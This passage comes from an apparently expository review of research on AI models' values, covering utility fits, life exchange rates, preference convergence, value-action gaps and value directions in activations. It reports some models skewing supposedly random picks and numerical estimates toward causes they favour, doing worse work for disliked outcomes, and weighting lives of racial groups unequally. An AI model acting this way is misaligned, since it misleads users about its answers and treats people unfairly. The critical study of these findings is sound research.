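A further test in the same paper supports this reading. For each ladder, the team fitted a regression to 80 percent of the pairs, using the step number and the identity of the comparison statement, and then predicted choices on the rest. They scored the predictions by AUC, the probability that the regression ranks a trial the ladder statement won above one it lost (0.5 is guessing). When they repeated this with the step numbers shuffled, the AUC was about 0.76 for Opus and 0.62 for Nano without reasoning, so the comparison statement alone predicted Opus's choices better than Nano's.

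The average AUC over all models was 0.92 with the true step numbers and 0.66 with shuffled ones. The true numbers did significantly better on 95 percent of ladders. So almost every model had a preference for higher steps that carried over to pairs outside the fit. This is some of the generalization that critics of fitted utilities ask for, although it is compatible with many local reversals.

Flat curves also complicate the result about reasoning. In GPT-5.4, reasoning raised monotonicity by 17 to 33 points but lowered the share of curves with a trend by 9 to 12 points, so part of the gain may come from flatter curves, where choices depend less on the ladder. Reasoning raised Nano's AUC by 8.9 points, but its shuffled baseline also rose by 6.4 points. In the instruction-tuned GLM-4.5, reasoning reduced monotonicity from 79.5 to 70.7 percent. Reasoning changes these scores, but the evidence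 that it generally makes preferences more coherent is weak.

The 20 trials per pair also amount to little more than one answer for each order of the options, because Ajayi and colleagues set the temperature to 0, which makes a model give its most probable answer nearly every time. Most win rates should therefore be close to 0, 0.5 or 1. If a model switches from choosing on content to always choosing the first option, the win rate drops from 1 to 0.5, which fails the curve. The trend test treats the 20 trials as independent, so it probably finds too many significant trends.

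The GLM-4.5 base model may have failed so often because the team scored it using the probabilities it assigned to the two letters instead of counting its answers. Probabilities almost never tie, so even a tiny dip can make a curve fail. The paper's supplement suggests that the model's curves trended downward, but a test that counts only upward trends found them in 87.4 percent of cases, which is hard to reconcile with that suggestion.

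A fairer score would use only curves whose win rate changes by some minimum amount between the bottom and top steps, and would report how many curves qualify. It would also distinguish small dips from drops that cross 0.5. If the win rate drops from 0.90 to 0.85, the model still prefers the ladder statement. Only a drop through 0.5 produces the inconsistency that motivated the test, where a model prefers A to B and improved A to A, but prefers B to improved A.

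### Whether the two findings conflict

*Utility Engineering* reports high coherence that grows with capability, while *Incoherent Values?* reports considerable incoherence and no increase with capability. Their findings about how coherent models are can both be true, because strict monotonicity is a harder standard to meet than a Thurstonian utility model.

Suppose one step of a ladder has a mean utility 1.0 above that of the comparison statement, and the two variances sum to 0.5. Its win rate is Φ(1.0/√0.5) ≈ 0.92. The next step has a higher mean, 1.2 above the comparison, but its utility varies more, so the variances sum to 2 and its win rate is Φ(1.2/√2) ≈ 0.80. Because the curve falls from 0.92 to 0.80, it fails the test, even though the means are in the right order and a Thurstonian model describes both choices perfectly.

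How far apart the outcomes are also matters. Most pairs drawn from asteroids, kayaks and falling poverty rates are far apart, so a rough ordering predicts choices between them well, but neighboring steps on a ladder are close together. If two steps differ by 0.1 in mean utility and have variances of 0.25 each, a perfectly fitted utility model predicts that the better one will be chosen in only 56 percent of direct comparisons. The ladder result is therefore a reason for caution when predicting a model's choices between similar outcomes, even if it ranks very different outcomes clearly.

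The disagreement about scale is more direct, but the evidence is uneven. The ladder study has only three sizes in one family, all much newer than the models behind the original trend, so it can't rule out that coherence rises among weak models and then levels off.

One of the study's measures does rise with size. Without reasoning, Nano, Mini and Standard put 24, 56 and 70 ladders in perfect order when they compared the steps directly. With reasoning, the numbers were 64, 79 and 85. The rise may partly reflect competence, since a model has to understand two similar statements to see which describes the better outcome. GPT-5.5 also helped select the ladders, which could favor models from the same company. Still, it would be wrong to cite the study as evidence that no kind of coherence improves with size. Whether coherence improves depends on the test, so anyone making a claim about scale should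 name the test it relies on.

### Exchange rates between lives

The most disputed results in *Utility Engineering* concern the value of different people's lives. The team gave models outcomes in which N people from some group are saved from a terminal illness, and fitted a curve for each group:

U(N) = a ln N + b

Two outcomes are worth the same to the model when their utilities are equal. If groups 1 and 2 have the same slope a, this happens when

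N₁/N₂ = exp[(b₂ − b₁)/a]

The ratio is the exchange rate between the two groups. The team reported that GPT-4o's preferences equated roughly 10 American lives with one Japanese life, and roughly 10 Christian lives with one atheist life.

Because the exchange rate is exponential in utility, modest changes in utility change it greatly. With a slope of 0.5, a gap of 0.91 between the groups gives a rate of about 6 to 1, and a gap of 0.27 gives 1.7 to 1. The slope matters as much as the gap. If the number of people saved has little effect on a model's preferences, so that the slope is only 0.1, the same gap of 0.27 gives almost 15 to 1. An extreme exchange rate can therefore come from a mild preference between groups combined with low sensitivity to the number of people saved.

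A critic used the team's code to rerun the experiment with both the original prompt and a reworded one. The original options mentioned only the people who would be saved, while the new ones also stated that the people in the other option would die. With the original wording, the answers implied that one Japanese life was worth 6.2 American lives. The new wording reduced this to 1.7. The rate between Christians and atheists fell from 5.9 to 1.4, but the groups stayed in the same order.

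The critic argues that models treat the original options as pieces of news and pick the more welcome one. News that an American has been cured of malaria also suggests that malaria is spreading in the United States. Someone could reasonably prefer to hear about a cured Nigerian without valuing Nigerian lives more.

The paper's first author replied that the prompts were meant to compare the states of the world that such news implies. On this view, spelling out the deaths describes different states, so the utilities should differ. The malaria example also doesn't carry over to terminal illness, which occurs everywhere. The author added that letting models reason first brought the exchange rates much closer to 1, and compared the two sets of results to fast and slow human thinking. The author maintained that models have meaningful utilities but no single utility function.

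The reply supports the measurement better than the headline numbers. If rewording or reasoning can remove most of a difference, an exchange rate applies to a model only under a particular prompt and reasoning setting. It poorly predicts what a medical system would do with patient records and time to deliberate. The order of the groups is better supported because it held under rewording, though in only one alternative wording.

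An October 2025 update applied a similar method to newer, more capable models and still found very unequal rates in some of them. In Claude Sonnet 4.5's answers, saving a white person was worth one-eighth as much as saving a black person and one-eighteenth as much as saving a South Asian person. GPT-5's answers gave most racial groups almost equal value but gave white people one-twentieth as much as the others. Grok 4 Fast's answers were roughly even across race and sex.

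The update also reports that Claude Haiku 4.5 valued "undocumented immigrants" above every other category in the immigration test and put "illegal aliens" second from the bottom, although the two labels describe largely the same people. This is a strong reason for caution, because a model that was weighing lives would be expected to rank the two labels closer together. It may instead be reacting to the tone of the words. The robustness checks in *Utility Engineering* could easily miss this. GPT-4o's utilities correlated highly across seven languages, deliberate typos, different option labels and rephrased questions, but none of these changes swaps a sympathetic name for a hostile one. Anyone who repeats the experiment should describe each group in several ways and report how much the results vary.

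### Whether models converge on the same preferences

*Utility Engineering* also found that more capable models had more similar utilities. The team compared the models' lists of 500 mean utilities. Similarity rose with MMLU score across model families, and the spread among models with neighboring scores fell. The team suspects that overlapping training data is the cause. If so, a preference found in one large model would be a reasonable guess for another.

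Part of the convergence could come from better measurement. Random error lowers the correlation between two lists even if the underlying preferences agree:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(R₁ × R₂)

Here R₁ and R₂ are the reliabilities of the two lists, the share of variation in each that isn't noise. Suppose the true correlation is 0.9 for every pair of models. Two small models with reliabilities of 0.5 would show a correlation of 0.45, and two large ones with reliabilities of 0.95 would show 0.86. The large models would seem to have converged, even though their true preferences are no more alike than those of the small models. Researchers can check for this by measuring each model's utilities twice and correcting for the noise.

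In *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions*, Huang, Diggans and colleagues (2026) found much less agreement between models on more ordinary choices. They gave nine open models a description of a traveler and a departure airport, and asked for the probability of each of 300 possible destinations. They ran similar tests with restaurants and products. Each model was consistent with itself, and its five most probable options settled quickly over repeated runs. But the models differed a lot from one another, even within a family.

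For Llama models with 8 to 405 billion parameters, the Jensen–Shannon divergence between sizes was 0.36 to 0.50. This measure is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they overlap less. Changing the traveler's details or other parts of the prompt shifted a model's distribution by only 0.13 to 0.33. Two sizes named the same top five destinations in fewer than 13 percent of cases, but this criterion is strict and counts sharing four of the five as disagreement. The gaps between sizes were smaller in the Qwen and Mistral families.

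The studies differ in two ways that could explain the contrast. Huang and colleagues asked models to predict a traveler's choices, while *Utility Engineering* asked which outcome the model itself would prefer. The traveler's options were airports, which have no obvious ranking, whereas almost any capable model will rank a fall in poverty above an asteroid strike. A list with many such outcomes will produce high correlations between models even if they disagree about everything controversial. The October 2025 update also suggests such disagreement, since its models fell into about four groups with different patterns of exchange rates.

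The convergence result is therefore best read as agreement on a broad ranking of very different outcomes. It doesn't justify assuming that a small model's preference on a contested question will hold in a larger model, even in the same family. A more informative test would drop the pairs on which nearly all models and people agree, and check whether models' preferences on the rest still become more similar as size increases.

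## Checking whether stated preferences show up in behavior

A model can rank outcomes coherently even if the ranking affects nothing else it does. Someone who wants to save giant pandas will usually act on that, for example by giving money or working harder when pandas are at stake. To find out whether a model's preferences guide its behavior in a similar way, researchers have to measure them in one setting and look for their effects in another.

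*Utility Engineering* partly tested whether models act on their stated preferences by asking them open questions. One asked which one painting from the Isabella Stewart Gardner Museum the model would save from a fire. The model answered freely, and the team checked whether it had named the option with the highest utility. The share of such answers rose with MMLU score and passed 60 percent in the largest models. The team concludes that models increasingly use their utilities to guide decisions.

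The result suggests that the rankings aren't only a product of the A-or-B format. But naming a painting is still a statement of preference, and the model gives up nothing by making it. The open answer and the pairwise choices could also agree because both depend on information about which painting is most famous. More capable models have more information about the collection and choose more consistently, so agreement could rise with capability even if utilities didn't affect the open answer.

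### Preferred outcomes as incentives

Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested whether models do better work for outcomes they prefer. They first fitted utilities to the choices of seven instruction-tuned models in four domains: saving people of different religions, saving people from different countries, saving animals, and adopting political policies. The utilities predicted held-out choices with 94.4 percent mean accuracy.

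Qwen3.5 9B's choices (the model has 9 billion parameters) were predicted with 93.6 percent accuracy, compared with 93.4 to 95.6 percent for the other six models. Some of this accuracy comes from easy pairs, such as saving 1,000 people or saving one. On policies, which have no such numbers, accuracy was 88.9 percent for both Qwen3.5 9B and DeepSeek V3.2, a far larger model. At least in these domains, a model doesn't have to be large for its choices to be predictable.

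The models then wrote persuasive essays, abstracts for grant proposals, reports on technical incidents, and translations from Chinese. Each prompt described a contest in which a sponsor would fund a certain outcome if the model's entry won. Each prompt had two versions, identical except that the outcome came from the top third of that model's own ranking in one and from the bottom third in the other. For example, the sponsor might fund saving 60 giant pandas in one version and saving a single cockroach in the other.

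Three smaller models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI judged 8,400 pairs of entries, deciding each by majority. They saw each pair in both orders and did not see the stakes. The panel judged more than half of the pairs to be ties, which the win rates exclude. Further comparisons tested whether anything in a prompt could change the quality of the work.

| First version of the prompt | Second version | Wins for the first (%) | 95% interval |
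|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred outcome | Dispreferred outcome | 51.2 | 48.7–53.6 |
| Urges maximum effort | No such urging | 76.8 | 71.8–81.8 |
| Calls the model "world-class" | Calls it "skilled" | 61.2 | 57.1–65.7 |
| Harmful outcome | No outcome | 40.5 | 35.7–45.3 |

Preferred outcomes had no clear benefit in any of the 28 combinations of model and task, while urging effort helped in 25. The effort result shows that the models could produce better work and that the judges could recognize it. If the judges' decisions follow Thurstone's model, the 76.8 percent win rate for urging effort corresponds to a quality difference of 0.73 standard deviations, and the upper end of the interval for preferred outcomes, 53.6 percent, corresponds to 0.09. Any average benefit from a preferred outcome is therefore probably at most about an eighth of the benefit from urging effort.

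A larger gap in utility between the two outcomes didn't reliably raise the win rate either. The 10 percent of pairs with the largest gaps had a win rate of 57.3 percent, but this seems to come from political policies, where models did worse work for policies they disliked. Models also did worse work for harmful outcomes, such as funding bioweapons research. Zhou and Ackerman didn't measure each model's utility for these outcomes, but the models would presumably rank them very low. The evidence therefore gives more reason to doubt that preferred outcomes improve models' work than to doubt that strongly disliked outcomes worsen it.

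### Objections to the null result

Developers train these models to give good answers, so the models may already be performing near their best. Zhou and Ackerman checked this by comparing entries written for preferred outcomes with entries from the ordinary contest prompt. The effort instruction had easily beaten that prompt, so the models had room to improve on the writing tasks. But the entries written for preferred outcomes won only 48.6 percent of the time, which is no improvement. Preferred outcomes also didn't raise scores on math and coding benchmarks, but neither did urging effort, so those results provide little evidence about incentives.

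The effort instruction has its own weaknesses as a comparison. It made the incident reports about 66 words longer, and the judges tended to prefer longer reports. It is also a direct request, which instruction-tuned models learn to follow, whereas a promised donation includes no request. A model could therefore respond to the instruction and ignore the donation even if it has preferences.

The models may also have disbelieved the story about the sponsor. However, harmful outcomes did change their work in the same kind of contest prompt, and the models rarely expressed suspicion when they reasoned before writing. Preferred outcomes still had no effect on the essay task when the models could reason first. These results make disbelief a less likely explanation but don't rule it out, because training against harmful requests could make a model respond to the word "bioweapons" even if it thought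 the contest was fictional.

Another objection is that later training may have removed a link between preferences and effort that base models still have. People often write better when they care about the result, and a base model may have learned this from their writing. Ackerman agrees that testing base models would be interesting but sees no reason to expect them to act on preferences more readily. Nobody has run that test. The study also left out the leading models because of their cost.

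Even if all these objections fail, preferences could affect something other than the quality of the work. A human translator who cares about pandas may do equally good work for every client but prefer to work for a wildlife charity.

### Choosing tasks and pursuing outcomes

Models tend to choose tasks that they say they want to do. Nahum, Sklar and colleagues (2026), in *Motivation in Large Language Models*, asked five instruction-tuned models to rate their motivation for 1,305 tasks on a scale from 1 to 100. In separate sessions, the models saw 1,500 pairs of tasks and were told to choose one from each pair and do it. When a model made the same choice twice, it had rated the chosen task about 12 points higher than the other task on average.

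The pattern appeared in small models too. The gap was 10 points for Llama 3.1 8B and 11 for Mistral 7B, compared with 8 for GPT-4o mini, 14 for GPT-4o and 16 for Gemini 2.0 Flash. But ratings predicted choices less strongly in the small models. In the fitted regressions, a 10-point advantage in rating multiplied the odds of choosing a task by about 1.2 for Llama and 3.0 for GPT-4o. Some of this difference is probably due to noise in Llama's ratings, which changed by 16 points on average when the team repeated the question, compared with about 5 for the other models.

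This is weaker evidence of motivation than it looks, because the team stopped each model before it started the chosen task, so no model had to do what it chose. The list also included physical tasks that a language model can't do and requests that it should refuse, and low ratings for those may only be predictions of failure. Ackerman makes a similar point, and notes that the incentive study changed only the outcome, not the task.

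The two studies agree more than their conclusions suggest. In both, it was easier to make the work worse with a discouraging prompt than to improve it with a reward. When Nahum and colleagues promised $1,000 for one of the two tasks, the models chose it 81 percent of the time on average, but motivating prompts had mixed effects on the quality of the work. When a task was called futile, the models chose it less often and gave worse answers.

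Evidence from leading models, however, suggests that preferences can affect behavior. In *Value Leakage*, Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) asked models to rate 100 leisure activities and later to pick randomly between pairs of them for a group of friends. GPT-5.5's supposedly random choices closely followed its ratings (correlation 0.82). The correlation fell to 0.14 when the model could use a coin-flipping tool, and Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 showed no bias at their highest reasoning setting. The ratings may partly reflect what a model thinks is good for the friends, which the team couldn't fully separate from the model's own preferences.

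In an exploratory test, the same team told models to send bitcoin to a named recipient with a tool that always failed. Models tried more often for recipients they had said they liked, with correlations of 0.62 for Claude Opus 4.8, 0.50 for GPT-5.5 and 0.42 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. With fewer than 20 recipients, the lower correlations could easily be due to chance.

Another of their experiments resembles the writing contest. The user asked for an estimate, such as the number of spots on all living giraffes, and mentioned a bet that would send money to a good cause if the estimate was above a threshold and to a bad cause otherwise. A second version reversed the rule. Most models' estimates shifted toward the good cause. The effect isn't limited to the largest models, since an open Qwen model with 35 billion parameters wrote in its reasoning that it should aim for a number that would send the money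 to the good cause.

In the bet, the model can secure the outcome by giving a different number, while in the contest it has to write a better essay without knowing how good the essay must be. A preference might easily change an uncertain estimate without improving an essay. But the experiments also used different models and different measures of preference, so this explanation needs a test in which the same models do both tasks, with outcomes taken from their own rankings.

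### Stated values and chosen actions

Stated preferences and behavior can also differ on broad values, not just on particular outcomes. Shen, Clark and Mitra (2025), in *Mind the Value-Action Gap*, combined 12 countries with 11 topics, such as health and work, to make 132 scenarios. For each scenario and each of 56 values from Schwartz's theory, they generated one action that expresses the value and one that rejects it, or 14,784 actions in all. They prompted seven models to rate their agreement with each value in each scenario and, separately, to choose between the two actions. GPT-4o mini, for example, rejected social power in the scenario about health in Nigeria but chose the action that expressed it.

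The table shows how often the two answers conflicted, along with the F1 score, Shen and colleagues' main measure, averaged over the 12 countries.

| Model | Conflicting answers (%) | F1 score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 14.2 | 0.49 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 14.7 | 0.44 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 15.0 | 0.41 |
| GPT-4o mini | 15.5 | 0.56 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 16.1 | 0.46 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (distilled, 70B) | 16.3 | 0.51 |
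| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 19.2 | 0.18 |

The F1 scores make the gap look much larger than the percentages do. If B is the number of cases in which a model rejects the value in both tasks, and M is the number of conflicts, then

F1 = 2B / (2B + M)

Cases in which the model accepts the value both times don't count toward the F1 score, although they are the majority. The scores imply that GPT-4o mini rejected the value in both tasks roughly 740 times and GPT-3.5 Turbo only about 160 times. That accounts for most of the difference between their scores of 0.56 and 0.18, since their rates of conflict are less than 4 percentage points apart. Shen and colleagues acknowledge that the imbalance lowers F1 scores and put the score of a random classifier at about 0.3.

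Even the conflict rates may be too high. When people from the relevant cultures checked a sample of 90 items, they judged 88 percent of the actions correct. If about one action in eight doesn't properly express or reject its value, labeling errors could produce a substantial share of the conflicts. The models also choose actions by answering multiple-choice questions, so the study compares two kinds of statement more than it compares statements with behavior.

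The study gives no clear sign that larger models are more consistent. Llama 3.3 70B had slightly fewer conflicts than Gemma 2 9B but a lower F1 score, and whether GPT-4o or GPT-4o mini does better also depends on the measure. These comparisons mix model families and training methods, so they don't rule out an effect of size.

### Longer answers and repeated games

Most people ask models for advice rather than a single-letter answer, and a model's values may look different in a long answer. Nair and Wang (2026), in *Do Language Models Think Consistently?*, compared short and long answers using 1,360 everyday dilemmas and 301 values. For the short answers, the model chose one of two actions, each linked to a set of values. They treated each choice as a match between two teams of values and used a rating system from online games to estimate how strongly the model favored each value.

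In the long format, the model wrote 5, 10 or 20 arguments in order of preference, and GPT-4o identified the values in each. If privacy first came up in the second of ten arguments, its position was 0.2. A lower average position over many answers meant a stronger preference for that value.

Scores from the short and long formats were only weakly correlated. Scores from answers with 5 arguments also differed from those with 10 or 20, though the two longer formats agreed better with each other. The weak correlation between short and long formats is a good reason not to infer what a model will advise from a multiple-choice test, but it may partly come from the scoring. A model might put the conventional arguments first, and a rating based on wins measures something different from a position in a list. Noise also matters, since OLMo 7B was inconsistent even when it repeated the same long task.

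Nair and Wang tested base and instruction-tuned versions of five models, all with 7 to 9 billion parameters, so their results don't cover larger models. The instruction-tuned versions were modestly more consistent between short and long answers, which is another reason to keep them in a separate series from base models.

Games let researchers observe repeated decisions that have consequences. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts, 2026) used three games in which private gain conflicts with a shared good, including one about a common resource that players can exhaust. Preferences estimated from 15 standard economic tests did not consistently predict how models played these games. Estimates from one game did help predict play in the others, so the models' behavior had some consistency that the standard tests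 did not capture.

Abels and colleagues fitted preferences together with decision habits, such as planning only one round ahead or repeating the previous move. A model with a preference for preserving a fishery might still overfish it through poor planning, and anyone who looked only at its catch would conclude that it had no such preference. If larger models plan better, their behavior could move closer to their stated preferences without any change in their values, so a study of model size should estimate planning and preferences separately.

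## Testing whether value directions follow the human pattern

A model's answers are only indirect evidence of how it relates one value to another, because they also depend on wording, option order and planning. Its activations provide separate evidence. If the model follows the human pattern, the activation directions for related values should be more alike than those for conflicting ones. In *Steering Geometry* (September 2026), Abootorabi and colleagues tested this in 14 base models and compared the results by size.

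### From paired answers to a score

The test uses the 19 values in Schwartz's refined list and a twentieth, objectivity, which other researchers added later. For each value, the team sampled 200 questions, each with one answer that expresses the value and one that is neutral about it. Most of the material comes from a collection of arguments that annotators had labeled with values. People wrote the value-expressing answers in that collection, and a language model wrote the neutral ones. The team checked 100 generated answers by hand and found 89 valid.

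The team ran both answers through the model and recorded its activations at the layer where the two kinds of answer were easiest to tell apart, so the choice of layer did not depend on the circle. They then used CAA to compute one direction per value from the difference between the activations for the two kinds of answer.

The 20 directions probably have a lot in common, if only because each also captures the difference between human and machine writing. To remove the common part, the team subtracted the average of all 20 directions from each one. They then measured how similar two directions u and v are by their cosine, which is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite ways. With two numbers per direction,

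cosine = (u₁v₁ + u₂v₂) / (length of u × length of v)

Suppose the direction for benevolence is (3, 1), the direction for power is (3, −1), and the average of all 20 directions is (3, 0). Without centering, the cosine between benevolence and power is (9 − 1)/10 = 0.8, so the two values look closely related. Centering subtracts the average from each direction, which leaves (0, 1) and (0, −1), with a cosine of −1.

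The target similarities come from the circle. If the 20 values are equally spaced, neighbors are 18 degrees apart, and the target for any pair is the cosine of the angle between them:

- Caring for people close by and concern for all people are neighbors, so their target is cos 18° ≈ 0.95.
- Caring and independent thought are five steps apart, so their target is cos 90° = 0.
- Caring and dominance over others are ten steps apart, on opposite sides of the circle, so their target is cos 180° = −1.

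Twenty values form 190 pairs. The team ranked the pairs once by target and once by measured similarity, then correlated the two rankings. A score of 1 means the rankings agree completely, and 0 means they are unrelated. Only the order counts, so measured similarities of 0.3, 0.1 and −0.05 for the three pairs above would agree perfectly with their targets.

### Results by size

The table shows the scores for CAA directions in base models.

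| Family | Parameters (billions) | Rank correlation with the circle |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 | 0.8, 2, 4, 9 | 0.25, 0.34, 0.41, 0.46 |
| Qwen2.5 | 7, 14, 32 | 0.24, 0.31, 0.33 |
| Gemma-3 | 1, 4, 12 | 0.13, 0.30, 0.41 |
| Gemma-4 | 31 | 0.38 |
| Llama 3.1 | 8 | 0.37 |
| Mistral | 7 | 0.32 |
| Falcon | 7 | 0.20 |

The score rose with each increase in model size in all three families with several sizes. If size had no effect and every order were equally likely, the chance of this would be 1/24 × 1/6 × 1/6, or about 1 in 860. The trend within families is therefore probably real, but it may not be due to size alone, because a developer may have trained its larger models differently, as Google did with Gemma 2.

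From the smallest to the largest model in a family, the score rose by 0.15 to 0.26 per tenfold increase in size. The gain per doubling was smallest between the two largest models in each family. In Qwen2.5, it was 0.08 between 7 and 14 billion parameters and 0.02 between 14 and 32 billion. Another measure, the average similarity of closely related values minus that of values from opposing groups, also showed some signs of leveling off. It rose with size in Qwen3.5 but fell from 0.30 to 0.27 between the two largest models in both Gemma-3 and Qwen2.5.

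Size is a poor predictor of score across model families. The 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 scored about the same as the 2-billion-parameter Qwen3.5. The 31-billion-parameter Gemma-4 scored below the 12-billion-parameter Gemma-3 and the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3.5. Across all 14 models, the rank correlation between size and score is only about 0.44. Abootorabi and colleagues infer from Gemma-4 that how well a model matches the circle is independent of its general performance. Gemma-4 alone is not enough evidence for that, but it does show that a large and capable model can match the circle less well than a small one.

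The team also scored the average activation for the value-expressing answers without subtracting the average for the neutral ones. These raw activations scored 0.16 to 0.22 in Qwen3.5 and 0.14 to 0.19 in Qwen2.5, with no steady trend. The team takes this as a sign that the gains with size don't simply come from richer activations. But the comparison may not be fair. In the raw activations of Qwen3.5 9B, the gap between related and opposing values was 0.0009, compared with 0.39 for CAA. One would expect a gap this small if the team hadn't centered the raw averages, since each would still contain the same large common part.

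Instruction tuning lowered the CAA score of Qwen3.5 9B from 0.46 to 0.24, a drop slightly larger than the whole gain from 0.8 to 9 billion parameters. The scores of the raw activations and of all seven extraction methods fell too. The team tested only this model, so it isn't known whether other developers' tuning has the same effect. If it does, mixing base and instruction-tuned models in one series could hide a real effect of size or even make it appear reversed.

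### Directions optimized for behavior

CAA starts from differences that already exist in a model's activations. Other methods search for a direction that has a desired effect. One of them, optimization steering, adds a trial direction to the activations and adjusts it to minimize

−Σ log P(value-expressing answer) − Σ log [1 − P(neutral answer)]

Abootorabi and colleagues tested three methods that optimize for behavior in this general way. The methods scored 0.03 to 0.12 in the base version of Qwen3.5 9B and −0.05 to 0.11 in Llama 3.1 8B. None of these scores differed significantly from zero.

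This may happen because the formula rewards any direction that makes the value-expressing answer more likely, whether or not the model represents the value that way. The search could therefore settle on a shortcut, such as emphatic writing, that works for both benevolence and power. Centering would then remove this shared shortcut and leave mostly chance effects of the search. CAA would also pick up whatever distinguishes the two values, because the texts differ in that respect. If this explanation is right, repeating the search for one value from different starting points should often give quite different directions, which would be easy to check.

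Weaker steering by the optimized directions would be a simpler explanation, but it can't be the whole explanation. In Qwen3.5, these directions raised the choice of value-expressing answers by 5.5 to 9.6 percentage points, compared with 9.4 to 11.7 for methods based on activation differences, so the team has some reason to call the two groups comparable. In Llama, the optimized directions gained only 6.0 to 7.5 points, while CAA and two related methods gained 18 to 20. But another method based on activation differences gained only 6.6 points there and still scored 0.31.

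The low scores are weak evidence about the models, since the same Qwen model reaches 0.46 with CAA. They still matter for steering, because directions that match the circle also tend to have more predictable effects on related values.

### Weaknesses in the evidence

Even the highest CAA scores are moderate. A correlation of 0.46 means the circle accounts for about a fifth of the variation in how the pairs rank (0.46² ≈ 0.21). Human data don't fit the circle exactly either, so it is hard to tell whether 0.46 is low without a human score, which is missing. To get one, researchers could take people's answers to a value questionnaire, compute the similarity of each pair of values, and correlate the 190 results with the same targets. A model's 0.46 would look impressive if people scored 0.6, but not if they scored 0.95.

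The study reports very small p-values, such as 2 in 100 billion for Qwen3.5 9B. The test used to calculate them treats the 190 pairs as independent, but the pairs are made from only 20 directions, so one badly estimated direction affects 19 pairs. A sounder test would shuffle the 20 value labels thousands of times and count how often a shuffled arrangement matches the circle as well as the real one. Every value has the same set of targets, which limits the standard deviation of the shuffled scores to about 0.08 at most. A score of 0.46 would therefore almost certainly remain significant. But if a few strong patterns dominate the directions, high scores arise by chance much more often than they would with independent pairs, and the correct p-value could be several orders of magnitude larger.

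P-values of this kind don't measure how much a score would change with different texts, so the team extracted the directions again from new samples and from paraphrased ones. The CAA score for Qwen3.5 9B was 0.44 with new texts and 0.46 with paraphrases. For Llama 3.1 8B, the scores were 0.53 and 0.49. These results are reassuring, but the new samples must have reused some texts, because the dataset has only 296 pairs for hedonism and 336 for interpersonal conformity, too few for two separate sets of 200.

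The paper also gives two CAA scores for the Llama 3.1 8B base model, 0.37 in the comparison of model families and 0.50 in the comparison of extraction methods, and doesn't explain the difference. Sampling variation is an unlikely cause, because 0.37 is below every score from the repeated extractions. The two comparisons may have used different layers, or one of the scores may be a mistake. The gap of 0.13 is larger than the 0.10 that Qwen2.5 gained between 7 and 32 billion parameters, and almost two-thirds of Qwen3.5's gain from 0.8 to 9 billion. It also affects the paper's conclusion that newer families match the circle better at similar sizes. The paper places Llama 3.1 behind Qwen3.5, but if 0.50 is the right score, the older Llama is ahead.

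A more basic problem is that the value labels overlap. The main source contains 9,324 arguments but yielded about 25,500 pairs, because annotators often gave one argument several value labels. An argument labeled with both caring and concern for all people can contribute to both directions and make them more alike. Part of the circle could come from the annotators, who know which values go together. To check this, the team built samples that favored arguments with a single label. On these samples, the score fell from 0.46 to 0.32 in Qwen3.5 9B and from 0.50 to 0.43 in Llama.

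The team notes that the raw activations also scored lower on these samples, and attributes part of the fall to the different mix of texts. But overlapping labels would inflate the raw scores too, so less overlap could also explain why they fell. Only about half of the new sample had a single label, so the scores might fall further without any overlap. If every model received the same texts, the overlap casts more doubt on the level of the scores than on their trend with model size.

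The trend may partly arise because CAA works less well in small models. Sparse activation steering first uses a second network to split the activations into many features, only a few of which are active at a time, and then computes the difference between the two kinds of answer. This method scored 0.46 in Qwen3.5 2B and 0.51 in the 9-billion-parameter model, while CAA scored 0.34 and 0.46. The gap between the two sizes was less than half as large with sparse activation steering. A small model may therefore contain more of the human pattern than simple averages show, but two sizes are too few to establish this.

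The study includes no model above 32 billion parameters, so any claim about the leading models is a forecast. If Qwen3.5's average gain of 0.20 per tenfold increase in parameters continued, a model with 900 billion parameters would score 0.86. That is unlikely, because the gains were small among the largest models in each family. It is even less likely for the versions people use, because scores fell after instruction tuning.

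### Trained and prompted values

*Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression* (Han, Lim and colleagues, 2026) also found the circle, using texts collected in a different way. The team studied whether a model uses the same internal directions for values it expresses unprompted and values it is told to express. They gave instruction-tuned models 26,334 questions that real users had asked chatbots, either with no further instruction or with a system prompt describing a value the model should hold. GPT-4o mini judged whether each response expressed the value. The team then took differences in average activation, as in CAA, to get a trained direction for each value from the responses without a system prompt and a prompted direction from the responses with one.

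The two directions for a value partly overlap. For each of the ten basic values, the team extracted the axis that the two directions have most in common. They then reduced these ten shared axes to positions on a plane, and rotated and scaled them to fit the Schwartz circle as closely as possible. They measured the fit with R², which is 1 for a perfect match. For comparison, they also fitted random directions and the real axes with shuffled labels.

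| Model | What was fitted | Shared axes | Random directions | Shuffled labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | Four broad groups | 0.60 | 0.53 | 0.46 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Four broad groups | 0.71 | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Four broad groups | 0.64 | 0.53 | 0.47 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | Ten values | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.17 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Ten values | 0.29 | 0.23 | 0.17 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Ten values | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.17 |

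Han and colleagues' conclusion that the shared axes recover the circle is too strong. The fit for the four groups is 0.6 or 0.7, but four points are easy to rotate into place, and random directions reach more than 0.5. The 95 percent intervals for real and random directions overlap in all three models. For the ten values, the real axes fit clearly better than random directions only in Qwen2.5 7B.

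In every model, the value directions fit the human circle better with their correct labels than with shuffled ones, so the order of the values isn't arbitrary. Shuffled labels fit worse than random directions, probably because the real directions form clusters, which fit a circle badly when mislabeled. These models seem to place related values near each other but follow the full circle only loosely.

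Qwen2.5 7B fits the human pattern better than the 1.5B version. This agrees with the trend in *Steering Geometry*, but it is only one comparison. The team also plotted the axes for four more models, including Qwen2.5 32B, and described the same layout in each, but gave no fit scores for them, so the plots can't show whether the match improves with size. All these models are instruction-tuned, so tuning evidently leaves some of the pattern in place, as the score of 0.24 for the tuned Qwen3.5 also suggests.

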